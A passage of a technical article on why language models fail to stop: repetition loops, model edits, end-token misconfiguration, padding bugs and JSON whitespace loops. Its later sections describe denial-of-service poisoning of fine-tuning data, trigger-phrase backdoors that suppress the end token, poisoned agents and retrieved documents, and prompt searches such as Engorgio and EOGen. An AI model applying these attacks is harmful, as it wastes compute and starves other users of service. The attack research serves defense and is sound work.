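They tested the final edits on new seeds and six new prompts. Four were rephrased versions of earlier prompts, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. The 26B model sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so there the edit switched off experts instead of neurons. Each model produced 96 outputs before the edit and 96 after it:

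| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after | Ended normally before | Ended normally after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 6 | 1 | 90 | 81 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 18 | 2 | 85 | 87 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts switched off | 9 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 13 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| All four (384 outputs) | | 46 | 12 | 282 | 278 |

Loops fell by about three quarters, but the number of outputs that ended normally did not rise. One reason is that many soft loops end once the numbering reaches the last item. With thinking off, the unedited E4B looped in 9 of 48 outputs, but 47 of the 48 ended normally, including at least eight of the nine that looped. Outputs can also reach the cap without looping. With thinking on, the unedited 26B looped in only 5 of 48 outputs, but 40 reached the cap, some perhaps because the answer needed more than 1,536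 tokens.

The evidence for the edits is strongest for E4B. In both thinking modes, its edit left fewer loops than any of five random edits of the same size. The 26B edit did no better than random edits. All the loops occurred on the four rephrased prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the edits would help with unrelated tasks.

Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 repetition loops on the prompts that the researchers used to choose the edit. The edit was less effective on new prompts, where it removed five of the six loops but introduced three others, leaving four.

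The scores were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping outputs from E4B and six from 31B, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had edited. Even for two loops on the same prompt, the rankings of neurons had an average correlation of 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores are therefore useful only for suggesting edits to try.

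### Doom looping

Higher output caps revealed that the two larger models also suffer from doom looping, in which the model keeps correcting itself without reaching an answer. In one case, 31B spent thousands of tokens on the title of the sixth episode of *The Wire*, repeatedly proposing and rejecting "The Detail", the title of the second episode. Some of these outputs eventually settle into a tight loop. Others keep rephrasing the correction, so a program that looks for exact repetition misses them.

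Lazaridis and colleagues ran both models on the three problem lists with thinking on, using caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table covers 48 outputs:

| Model | Repetition penalty | Looped until the cap | Kept correcting until the cap | Ended normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | none | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | none | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
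| 31B | none | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | none | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the edits reduced loops but increased endless self-correction even more, so fewer outputs finished. This suggests that the underlying problem is missing knowledge, because suppressing repetition can't supply an episode title. Lazaridis and colleagues consider this likely but have not established it. The two smaller models did not have the problem, with at least 46 of 48 outputs ending normally in every long test.

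The 31B edit also mostly removed a useful letter-by-letter check. With the 4,000-token cap, the unedited model completed the constellation list in five of eight runs, after checking it this way. The edited model made the check in only one run and fell into doom looping in the others. Since the program sometimes mistook the check for a loop, losing it may account for part of the apparent improvement in 31B.

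### When the repetition penalty makes output longer

A mild repetition penalty of 1.15 helped more of the long outputs finish, but a stronger one kept other outputs from finishing. Lazaridis and colleagues asked E4B 30 times for a long program in Rust, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Without a penalty, all 30 answers ended normally. At a penalty of 1.30, only eight did. The other 22 reached the cap, and at least 20 of them contained invented commands or invalid code.

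A correct Rust program uses the same commands many times. Suppose the only candidates are the right command, with a score of 13, and an invented one, with a score of 11. Softmax gives the right command a probability of 88%. After its first use, a repetition penalty of 1.30 cuts its score to 10, and its probability drops to 27%. In one output, the model replaced "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist. The penalty then applies to each invented command too, so the code drifts further from valid Rust and may never reach a natural end.

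Hollows found the same conflict in JSON. The conflict also affects normal sentences. At 1.30, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

The damage depends on the model. All 90 of 31B's answers ended normally, 30 with no penalty, 30 with a penalty of 1.15 and 30 with 1.30. At 1.15, 29 of E4B's 30 answers ended normally, and the other was valid code that the cap cut off. The edited E4B did equally well without a penalty. But these results all come from one programming task, so they don't show that 1.15 is safe in general.

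### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) proposes a different cause for loops in reasoning models. The company, which develops small language models, uses "doom loop" for a passage that repeats until the context window is full, so the term mostly refers to tight loops.

According to Liquid AI, training makes some words too likely overall, including transition words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words can introduce a useful check or a new approach, but when the model is uncertain, they become an easy way to continue by restarting the same reasoning. Each repetition then makes another more likely, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, helps keep the loop going.

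Liquid AI counted which tokens most often started a loop in an early version of its model LFM2.5-2.6B:

| Token | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| the | 11.4% |
| So | 4.5% |
| Alternatively | 3.2% |
| Wait | 2.6% |
| But | 2.5% |

The four transition words started about 13% of the loops. The most common starter was "the", which is very common in English anyway. Liquid AI gives no figures for how often these tokens occur in reasoning that doesn't loop, so the table is only weak evidence that overtraining causes the problem. If overtraining is the cause, these tokens have the opposite problem from glitch tokens, which get too little training.

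The remedy, called Antidoom, targets the point where a loop begins. Liquid AI has the model answer prompts that tend to cause loops, then looks in its answers for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. In each passage, it marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected and chooses up to 20 other tokens that the model predicted as likely at that position.

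Training raises the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. Using several chosen tokens prevents any one of them from becoming overtrained in turn. Liquid AI also limits how often common tokens such as "Wait" and "So" appear as the rejected token, because suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning.

Training stops when the chosen tokens score higher than the rejected ones in about 35% of the examples. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. On the early LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another one to two hours on one GPU.

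Liquid AI reports that the share of outputs with loops fell from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, and from 10.2% to 1.4% on its own model. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Since the training examples contain no new math or code, the company attributes the gain to the models completing answers that loops had cut short.

Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method themselves on Qwen3.5-4B. They took 400 prompts from Liquid AI's collection, which is designed to provoke loops, and used almost greedy decoding with a cap of 4,000 tokens. They compared Antidoom with their own kind of edit, this time reversing 100 neurons:

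| Version | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | Loops, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Ended normally | Grade-school math score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 95 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 42 | 166 | 95.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
| Antidoom, full training | 26 | 23 | not reported | 15.4% |

These results support Liquid AI's claim that Antidoom nearly eliminates loops in this model, and its warning about training for too long. However, an output without a loop may still be unfinished. Of the 181 outputs that originally looped, only 68 ended normally after Antidoom training that was stopped early. The other 113 still reached the cap, either because they needed more room or because the model kept correcting itself in new words.

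The method did not help Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 test outputs both before and after training. E4B had produced only 2,080 training examples, about a tenth as many as Qwen. Its loops were also mostly soft, and Liquid AI's detector often misses soft loops. The detector found 26 of the 44 Gemma outputs that people judged repetitive in the earlier sample.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 many chatbots answered that it had one. When users asked for the emoji, GPT-5 would enter a doom loop, producing a fish or a horse, correcting itself and trying again, sometimes many times.

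The researcher Theia Vogel analyzed the seahorse emoji case in a 2025 blog post. A passage quoted in duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* gives two possible reasons for the false claim that this emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, so the training data may contain their claims. Models may also generalize from the many other sea animal emojis in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

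Vogel also examined the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the final output step to earlier layers to see which tokens they favor. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) recounts that the late layers contained a representation that combined "seahorse" and "emoji". According to an explanation quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the output layer then compares this representation with every token, and the closest match is another emoji.

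A simplified example shows why the output layer gives no warning. Let the state vector s have three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and let s = (1, 1, 2). Multiplying each output vector by s gives the scores:

| Candidate | Output vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 2) | 5 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 2) | 6 |

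Softmax compares only the candidates that exist, giving the fish and the horse about 49% each and the word about 2%. These probabilities don't show that the best match is missing. In practice, most emoji take several tokens, so the model makes this choice in stages.

Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can process it like any other input, and a correction becomes likely. But the text still contains the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so another attempt is likely to follow the correction. The cycle ends if the model writes that there is no such emoji, offers another emoji as a substitute, or reaches the output cap.

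The model hasn't learned that there is no seahorse emoji, and its vocabulary only determines which wrong emoji appears. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge is correct and that the fault lies in its vocabulary, which lacks a seahorse token. This is unconvincing because most real emoji have no token of their own either, yet models can write them. No change to the vocabulary could produce a character that Unicode doesn't contain.

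Differences between chatbots also suggest that knowledge is a factor. In a comparison described in heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there was no such emoji, although they can't have a token for it either. Gemini even mentioned the online discussions about it. GPT-5 produced a long series of wrong emoji before reaching the right answer, and Claude did little better.

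Extra reasoning may help. A user on the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT answered correctly after thinking for nearly two minutes. Another commenter suggested that reinforcement learning helps because it trains models on their own outputs, including failed attempts like these. When a third user asked ChatGPT why models make this mistake, it gave a sensible explanation but then made the mistake itself, adding a "fun fact" that the emoji does exist and the usual string of wrong attempts.

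Most of these answers were probably far too long for the question but were not stalls. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, which users created in September 2025, recorded 233,284 tokens over 360 calls to six models, or about 650 per call. In March 2026, Spicker still described wrong emoji as the usual result but reported no tests. The results for specific models date from the GPT-5 generation, so they do not show whether the models of late 2026 still make the mistake.

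## Stop tokens that are misconfigured, untrained or blocked

A model can give a correct answer, produce an end token and still continue to the output limit, because the software running it checks for a different end token. Faulty fine-tuning can also prevent a model from learning to produce the end token. Software that forces output into a fixed format can block the token just when the model would produce it.

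### Why a chat model has several end tokens

A base model needs only one end token, for the end of a document. For a chat model, a chat template turns the conversation into a single text, with special tokens around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. The prompt finishes with the opening of an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Training on such conversations teaches the model to write an end-of-turn token when its reply is complete.

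Some models also need to pause in the middle of a reply. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide to the prompt format of that model family, lists three end tokens:

- End of text, which only the base models write.
- End of turn, which means that the reply is complete.
- End of message, which means that the model has called a tool, such as a code interpreter, and needs the result before it can continue.

Software that stops at every token marking an ending can also cut outputs short. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, for example, use a format called Harmony (OpenAI, 2025), in which the model writes its reasoning and its answer as separate messages. The same token closes every message except the last, so software that stopped there would cut the output off after the reasoning, before the answer. Generation should instead stop at either of two other tokens, one used after the final answer and one after a tool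 call.

The stopping probability h therefore depends on the software as well as the model. If S is the set of tokens at which the software stops, then:

h(t) = sum of p(e) over all tokens e in S

Suppose a model has finished its answer and gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 97% and the end-of-text token 0.01%. Then h is 97.01% if S contains both tokens, but 0.01% if S contains only the end-of-text token.

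### When the software waits for the wrong token

This happened when Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gave end of text as the token at which Llama 3 stops, and the model's generation settings listed only that token. But the chat version ended its replies with the end-of-turn token. On the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, abhi-db, in *Update generation_config.json*, reported that the model therefore kept writing. The failure works like this:

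1. The model completes its answer and writes the end-of-turn token.
2. The software finds no match in its list, adds the token to the text and runs the model again.
3. In the training conversations, the header of another message usually came next, so the model writes a header.
4. The model writes that message too and ends it with another end-of-turn token, which the software also ignores.

One user saw the model write the user's next message. Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome Llama 3*, included sample code that worked around the problem by passing both end tokens to the software. But a command elsewhere in the post misspelled the end-of-turn token by one letter, so copying that command probably would not have helped.

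The maintainers accepted abhi-db's proposed change, which put both tokens in the settings file. This did not help everyone immediately, and one user still got an endless series of end-of-turn tokens and empty assistant headers. Some chat programs needed changes to their own settings, and converted copies of the model needed a separate fix.

The same kind of fault still occurred in late 2025. The developer kitaekatt documented it in *fix(gguf): Use EOS token ID from GGUF metadata instead of HF tokenizer*, for Gemma 3 running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model was stored in GGUF, a common file format for compressed models. The GGUF file correctly identified the end token as number 106, the end-of-turn token, but vLLM used number 1, from a separate tokenizer file. Gemma answered a greeting in one sentence, wrote the end-of-turn token, and then repeated it until it reached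 the output cap.

The developer first reported that the repair worked, then found two bugs that had kept it from taking effect. In March 2026, *Consolidate Gemma2/3 GGUF fixes for correctness on Blackwell* (kitaekatt, 2026) replaced it with a combined set of Gemma fixes, which vLLM had still not adopted as of May.

The fault keeps returning because several files can each name an end token, and programs differ in which one they read. According to the documentation of Forgather, a machine-learning project, the generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library takes the end token from the generation settings file, or from the model's main configuration file if the first is missing, and ignores the one that the tokenizer names. Until a fix in December 2025, mlx-lm, which runs models on Apple computers, read only the main configuration file (cubist38, 2025, *Enhance load_config function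 to check for config file existence*).

Newer models have had similar problems. Qwen released the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 without the generation settings file but included it with a larger version, according to friday-and-co's *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)*, an altered copy of the 9B model. In *What actually is the EOS token for this model?*, jukofyork pointed out that the generation settings for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, named a different end token from the model's other files.

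| Model and software | Source of the end token | Token the software waited for | Token the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Transformers | Generation settings | End of text | End of turn |
| Gemma 3, vLLM | Tokenizer file | End of sequence (1) | End of turn (106) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM or SGLang | Main configuration file | End of text (248044) | End of turn (248046) |

These reports come from individual users and developers, so they show that the fault occurs but not how often. The fault can also be hard to notice because many programs hide special tokens. A user of the faulty Gemma setup might see a normal one-sentence answer that took a long time, while the server generated thousands of hidden end tokens.

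### How padding can unteach stopping

Correcting the settings doesn't help if the model never writes the end token. Fine-tuning can cause this through padding. Training software processes several examples together and needs them to be the same length, so it extends the shorter ones with padding tokens. It leaves these tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because the model doesn't need to predict them.

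GPT-2 has no padding token, and developers often use its end token instead. If the software then excludes every token that matches the padding token, it also excludes the real end token. Take the training text "The sky is blue" with one end token and two padding tokens. After "The", the model has six tokens to predict:

| Token to predict | Separate padding token | End token also used as padding |
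|---|---|---|
| sky | counts | counts |
| is | counts | counts |
| blue | counts | counts |
| end token | counts | ignored |
| padding | ignored | ignored |
| padding | ignored | ignored |

This problem doesn't show up in the loss. Suppose the model gives each of the three words a probability of 50% and the end token 0.1%. With a separate padding token, the average loss is 2.25, mostly because of the end token. If the end token is also used for padding, the average is only 0.69, although the model is just as unlikely to stop. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user reported that the loss fell steadily during fine-tuning, but every output ran to the length limit. A later reply traced the problem to the exclusion of the padding token from the loss.

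With shared padding, the end token is never the correct answer, so training does not teach the model to stop and can only lower the end token's score, as it does for vocabulary entries that never occur in the training data. Each reduction is tiny in the middle of a sentence, where the end token is already improbable, so a chat model that already stops reliably may keep doing so for a while. A base model that is new to the chat format never learns when to stop.

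A separate padding token avoids the problem, and Llama 3.1 has one for this purpose. Software can also exclude padding by its position instead of its token number. A reply in the forum thread *How to convert from base to instruct* recommends ending every training example with the end-of-turn token and including that token in the loss. It warns that editing the configuration afterwards does not teach a model to stop. The raw output usually shows which repair a model needs. If it contains end-of-turn tokens that the software ignored, the settings are wrong. If it contains none, training is the likely cause.

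### When the format forbids stopping

Even a well-trained model with correct settings can't stop if the software forbids the end token. Programs that process a model's answer often need it in an exact format, such as JSON. Asking for the format in the prompt does not guarantee it, so the Harmony guide tells developers to enforce it with a grammar during sampling. A grammar is a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next. The software removes all others and rescales the remaining probabilities:

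p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)

A JSON object is complete only after its last closing bracket. Until then the grammar excludes the end token, so h is exactly zero. Normally the model completes the object and stops. But JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between elements, so a model can keep adding them indefinitely without violating the grammar.

Suppose the prompt doesn't mention JSON and the model is about to answer in ordinary prose:

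| Next token | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ordinary prose | 95% | 0% |
| End token | 4% | 0% |
| Line break | 0.9% | 90% |
| Opening bracket | 0.1% | 10% |

If these probabilities stayed the same, the model would write nine line breaks on average before the bracket. But repetition makes further repetition more likely, and if the probability of a line break rose to 99.99%, the average would be about 10,000. Greedy decoding would choose the line break every time.

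OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, whose examples use GPT-5.6, still warned that in JSON mode, without an explicit instruction to produce JSON, the model may write "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. The API returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context, but a prompt that mentions JSON for some other reason would pass this check even without an instruction to produce JSON.

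The guide recommends using a newer feature, also called Structured Outputs, instead of JSON mode wherever possible. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the feature makes answers follow a schema, which is the developer's specification of the fields that must appear. A schema may still permit extra whitespace or very long text inside a field. Users discussed both problems in the forum thread *API response is not JSON parsable despite specified response format*.

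The evidence that whitespace loops still occur with schemas is anecdotal. In a 2026 thread, *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time*, one user wrote that such loops had persisted for over two years across all models. But the errors first reported there were mostly missing commas and brackets, and nobody had supplied a reproducible example of a loop. Users have reported similar problems with Google's models, including one in *Gemini-2.5-flash generates infinite token sequences* who described endless line breaks or tabs when the model tried to write non-English characters in structured output.

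### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also teach a model not to stop by planting harmful examples in its training data. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first gave seven models 125 plain requests for long output, such as repeating a word thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, with average output lengths below 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write more than the longest answers in their fine-tuning data, so they added a longer answer.

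They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API on ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI accepted. Nine were normal, and one contained a repetitive answer as long as the output cap of 16,384 tokens. This cost less than a dollar. The researchers then tested the models on 100 new requests for repetition and on two sets of ordinary prompts, WizardLM and MT-Bench. The table gives mean lengths in tokens:

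| Model | Fine-tuning data | Repetition requests | WizardLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 normal examples | 489 | 321 | 214 |
| GPT-4o | 9 normal, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 316 | 205 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 normal examples | 584 | 462 | 371 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 normal, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 450 | 378 |

The poisoned models repeated the requested word but ignored the requested number of repeats. Answers to ordinary prompts kept their length and quality, so a standard quality test would miss the attack. The attack was also narrow. On GPT-4o mini, a single poisoned training example that asked for a long article led to outputs of only 1,433 tokens on average, even when the prompt repeated the training request.

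A second version of the attack assumes that the attacker publishes the whole model and so controls its training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on a public instruction dataset in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger phrase and an answer without an end token. In one variant they changed nothing else, and in another they replaced the answers with short repetitive ones. A third variant kept the original answers but added a term to the loss for the poisoned examples:

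loss = λ × (1/K) × Σ log p(end token at position i) + ordinary loss

K is the number of tokens in the answer. Because training minimizes the loss, the new term pushes the end token's probability down at every position. These are the mean lengths on WizardLM prompts with the trigger phrase added, again with a cap of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | No poisoning | End token removed | Removed, repetitive answers | Removed, end token suppressed |
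|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2 13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3 8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Removing the end token from the poisoned examples had almost no effect by itself except on Mistral. A missing end token does not teach a model to continue, and the other 99% of the examples still taught it to stop. The padding error differs because it removes the end token from every example. The suppression term caused most of the effect in the strongest variant. With it, Llama 2 7B produced 14,824 tokens on average even when the poisoned examples kept their end tokens. Without the trigger, all the poisoned models wrote answers of roughly normal length.

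Gao and colleagues called for defenses in fine-tuning services and noted that rising output caps make such attacks more damaging. OpenAI's cap rose from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 for GPT-4o.

They also poisoned agents (models that use tools). With the trigger present, coding agents always wrote a program that never ends, and agents that operate a computer issued a command to wait for more than a day in 90 to 100% of attacks. A limit on output tokens would not stop either attack, because the model writes only a few tokens and the delay comes from running the tool.

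## Searching for token sequences that delay the stop

An attacker without access to a model's training can't poison it, but can still search for a prompt that keeps the stopping probability h low. The sponge examples of 2020 came from such a search, guided by energy use or response time. Later methods measure the end token's probability or the output's length instead.

### What the search optimizes

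A white-box attacker can compute h at every step and use gradients to estimate how each token of the prompt affects it. The usual aim is to make the sum of h over the whole output small. When h is small, 1 − h is close to e⁻ʰ, so the chance of passing n tokens is about:

P(L > n) ≈ e^−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n))

The search is difficult because h depends on the output as well as the prompt. Changing the prompt or drawing a new random sample can change the output, so a prompt tuned to one output may stop working as soon as the model writes an unexpected token.

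A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, so the search scores each candidate sequence by output length. This works on any model that returns text, but the score is noisy because each output is a single random draw. The search can also be expensive, since the attacker pays for every long output.

### Small changes to ordinary sentences

Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *LLMEffiChecker*, started with ordinary sentences and changed one to three characters or words. The white-box version minimizes this quantity, averaged over the n tokens of the output:

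f = (1/n) × Σ [p(end token at position i) + p(chosen token at position i)]

The first term delays the end token, and the second makes the current output less likely, which pushes the model toward a different and possibly longer one. The tool uses gradients of f to find the most influential word in the sentence, then tries several changes to that word and keeps the one that gives the longest output. The black-box version instead deletes each word in turn and picks the one whose deletion changes the output length most.

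The nine test models were small, mostly translators, with output caps ranging from 200 to 512 tokens. Replacing a single word made outputs from one Helsinki-NLP translator 28 times as long on average in the white-box version and 27 times as long in the black-box version. On two English-German translators, the white-box version increased output length by only 25% and 34%.

LLMEffiChecker has done worse on some newer models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* that it shortened the outputs of Samantha, a chat version of Llama 2, from 314 to 173 tokens. They suggest that subword tokenization and a greater tolerance of typing errors protect newer models. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because LLMEffiChecker slowed down LaMini-GPT, a model based on GPT-2, which uses a form of subword tokenization called byte-pair encoding.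 It also had a substantial effect on Llama 2 13B in the LoopLLM experiments.

### A repeated greeting as the target

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (early 2024), Geiping, Shu and colleagues considered suppressing the end token but found it most effective to aim for a simpler target, a two-word greeting repeated 24 times. They searched for a 64-token prompt that made the model as likely as possible to begin its answer with this text.

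The attack uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which replaces tokens in the same way as LoopLLM's search. On LLaMA-2 chat, it raised the mean output length from 128 to 6,019 tokens, and to 14,613 with greedy decoding. Without the attack, the longest of 50 answers had 178 tokens.

Repeating the greeting took the model out of the chat format, and it then wrote gibberish without stopping. The prompt consisted only of word tokens, so the attack did not need emoji or rare scripts. The researchers acknowledge that it did depend on a high output cap.

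### Engorgio

Dong and colleagues' method, Engorgio, targets the end token directly. Because the output is unknown, the method optimizes the prompt and a stand-in for the output together.

The stand-in is a table of numbers called the proxy distribution. It has one row for each position in the text and one column for each vocabulary entry. Softmax, with some random noise added, turns each row into weights. The model then receives a weighted average of all the input vectors at each position instead of one definite token. Such averages can change gradually, so gradients can improve the whole table at once. The loss has two parts:

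loss = Σ h(i) + λ × Σ mismatch(i)

The first part is the sum of the stopping probabilities over all positions. The second measures how much each row of the table differs from the model's prediction for that position. Without it, the table could describe a text with a low h that the model would never write. After up to 300 steps, the attacker uses the most likely tokens from the first 32 rows as the prompt. Finding one prompt for LLaMA-7B took less than three minutes on an H100 GPU.

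The table below gives mean lengths in tokens, including the prompt, for six of the models. LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-2-7B are base models, and the others are chat models:

| Model | Length limit | Normal prompts | LLMEffiChecker | Sponge examples | Engorgio | Engorgio outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,053 | 1,278 | 2,019 | 95% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 834 | 901 | 1,024 | 100% |
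| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 173 | 285 | 3,952 | 95% |
| StableLM | 1,024 | 388 | 688 | 301 | 1,022 | 98% |
| ChatGLM | 1,024 | 263 | 182 | 685 | 980 | 95% |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 273 | 600 | 789 | 60% |

According to the paper's summary, outputs became roughly 2 to 13 times as long and reached over 90% of the limit. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) repeats both figures. Samantha had the largest increase. LLaMA-2-7B's outputs grew only 25% longer, despite a 100% success rate, because the model already hit the limit on 69% of normal prompts. Vicuna's outputs reached 77% of the limit, below the 90% in the summary.

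Temperature matters more, and the results for the chat models come from a temperature of 0.1, which is almost greedy decoding. At 0.7, a more common setting, the share of outputs that hit the limit fell from 98% to 33% on StableLM, from 90% to 24% on Samantha (with a limit of 1,024 tokens), and from 95% to 71% on ChatGLM. Most outputs were either short or close to the limit. In the short ones, the model often replied that it did not understand. Putting a readable request for a long answer before the Engorgio prompt raised StableLM's rate at 0.7 from 33% to 83%, although the request alone had little effect.

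Engorgio prompts can also affect other users. On a rented server running StableLM, a few attackers (for example, five among 100 clients) brought throughput close to zero. An attacker may not have to send the prompt. According to the survey, an attack called DrainCode uses gradients to plant harmless-looking snippets in the documents that a coding assistant retrieves. The assistant's outputs became 3 to 10 times as long, and 95 to 99% of the programs still passed their tests.

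Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, retested Engorgio and the repeated-greeting attack on three reasoning models. These are the mean lengths on grade-school math problems:

| Model | No attack | Repeated greeting | Engorgio | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 424 | 1,159 | 569 | 13,346 |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 829 | 1,450 | 3,298 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 364 | 850 | 1,980 |

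Engorgio made these answers 1.3 to 3.4 times as long, far less than its best results on the older chat models. The repeated greeting shortened QwQ's answers here and on two other sets of math problems. The team that made this comparison was promoting its own attack, but the weak results fit the drop Dong and colleagues saw when they raised the temperature.

Chatter Attack also uses gradients, but its target is a short phrase of doubt at the start of the answer. Other terms in its loss keep the model's attention on that phrase and make the model's predictions less certain. Miao and colleagues argue that a short target is easier to reach than a low h at thousands of positions, because a single stray token can disrupt the longer sequence.

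### EOGen and RL-GOAL

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, developed two black-box methods and a common measure for them. The Over-Generation Factor (OGF) is the output length L divided by the size of the model's context window C:

OGF = L / C

With a window of 4,096 tokens, an output of 8,192 tokens has an OGF of 2. The experiments allowed up to 16,384 new tokens, so a stall on a model with that window has an OGF of 4. By this measure, Geiping and colleagues' attack on LLaMA-2 chat averaged about 1.5.

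OGF does not show how much compute an output takes, because it measures length relative to the model's context window. Without an attack, LLaMA-2-7B wrote 1,477 tokens on average and Pythia 6.9B wrote 1,671. Pythia's OGF was 0.82 and LLaMA's was 0.36, mainly because Pythia's window is half the size. Outputs with an OGF above 1 run past the length the model was designed for, and a service that stops when the window is full would never produce them.

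The first method, EOGen, is an evolutionary search similar to the one for sponge examples:

1. Start with 20 prompts of three to seven tokens, using only tokens that spell English words.
2. Have the model continue each prompt once, and score the result.
3. Keep the ten best prompts, join parts of them to make new ones, and replace each token in the new ones with a probability of 5%.
4. Repeat for 500 generations, or about 10,000 outputs in total.

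If the output stalls, the score is its length minus 2 points for each prompt token. If it ends earlier, the score also drops by 5 points for every token left before the cap. With a five-token prompt, a stall at 16,384 tokens scores 16,374, while an output that ends after 1,000 tokens scores about −76,000.

Manu and colleagues then had each model continue the saved prompts ten more times. They compared the results with several kinds of prompt that involved no search. The table gives the mean OGF, with the share of outputs that reached an OGF of 2 in parentheses:

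| Prompt | Phi-3-mini | LLaMA-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGen | 1.39 (25.2%) | 0.47 (4.5%) | 0.49 (7.7%) |
| Three to seven random words | 0.51 (5.2%) | 0.42 (4.6%) | 0.50 (5.8%) |
| Request to babble forever | 0.96 (9.4%) | 0.40 (2.1%) | 0.19 (0.9%) |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.27 (1.0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.24 (1.2%) |
| Ordinary instruction followed by EOGen prompt | 0.74 (8.2%) | 0.58 (3.2%) | 0.59 (6.8%) |

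EOGen beats every baseline only on Phi-3, although the paper states that it does so on all three models. On LLaMA-2-7B, EOGen is barely ahead of random words on average and no better at producing very long outputs. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words have a slightly higher mean. LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder are both base models, and a few unrelated words give them no natural place to stop.

Luck probably explains some of the weak result. EOGen scores a prompt on one random output, so it can't distinguish a prompt that reliably keeps h low from one that happened to get a long output. On LLaMA-2-7B, 4.6% of outputs from random words reached an OGF of 2. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would include about 460 of these without any search. Many of the prompts that EOGen saved may have produced a long output by chance, then outputs of normal length when the team tested them again.

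The gain on Phi-3 is too large to dismiss like this. However, the team prompted Phi-3 without the chat template it was trained with, so the result may not apply to Phi-3 as a chatbot.

Appending an EOGen prompt to an ordinary instruction more than doubled the mean output length on all three models. The experiment did not test instructions followed by random words, so it doesn't show whether the increase came from the search or whether any meaningless ending would have the same effect.

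The second method, RL-GOAL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to write the attack, so the network learns from rewards instead of correct examples. The network receives a target output length and adds up to 64 tokens, one at a time, to an ordinary opening. The model under attack then continues the text, and the network's reward depends mainly on how close the output's length is to the target. The targets grow from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens during training.

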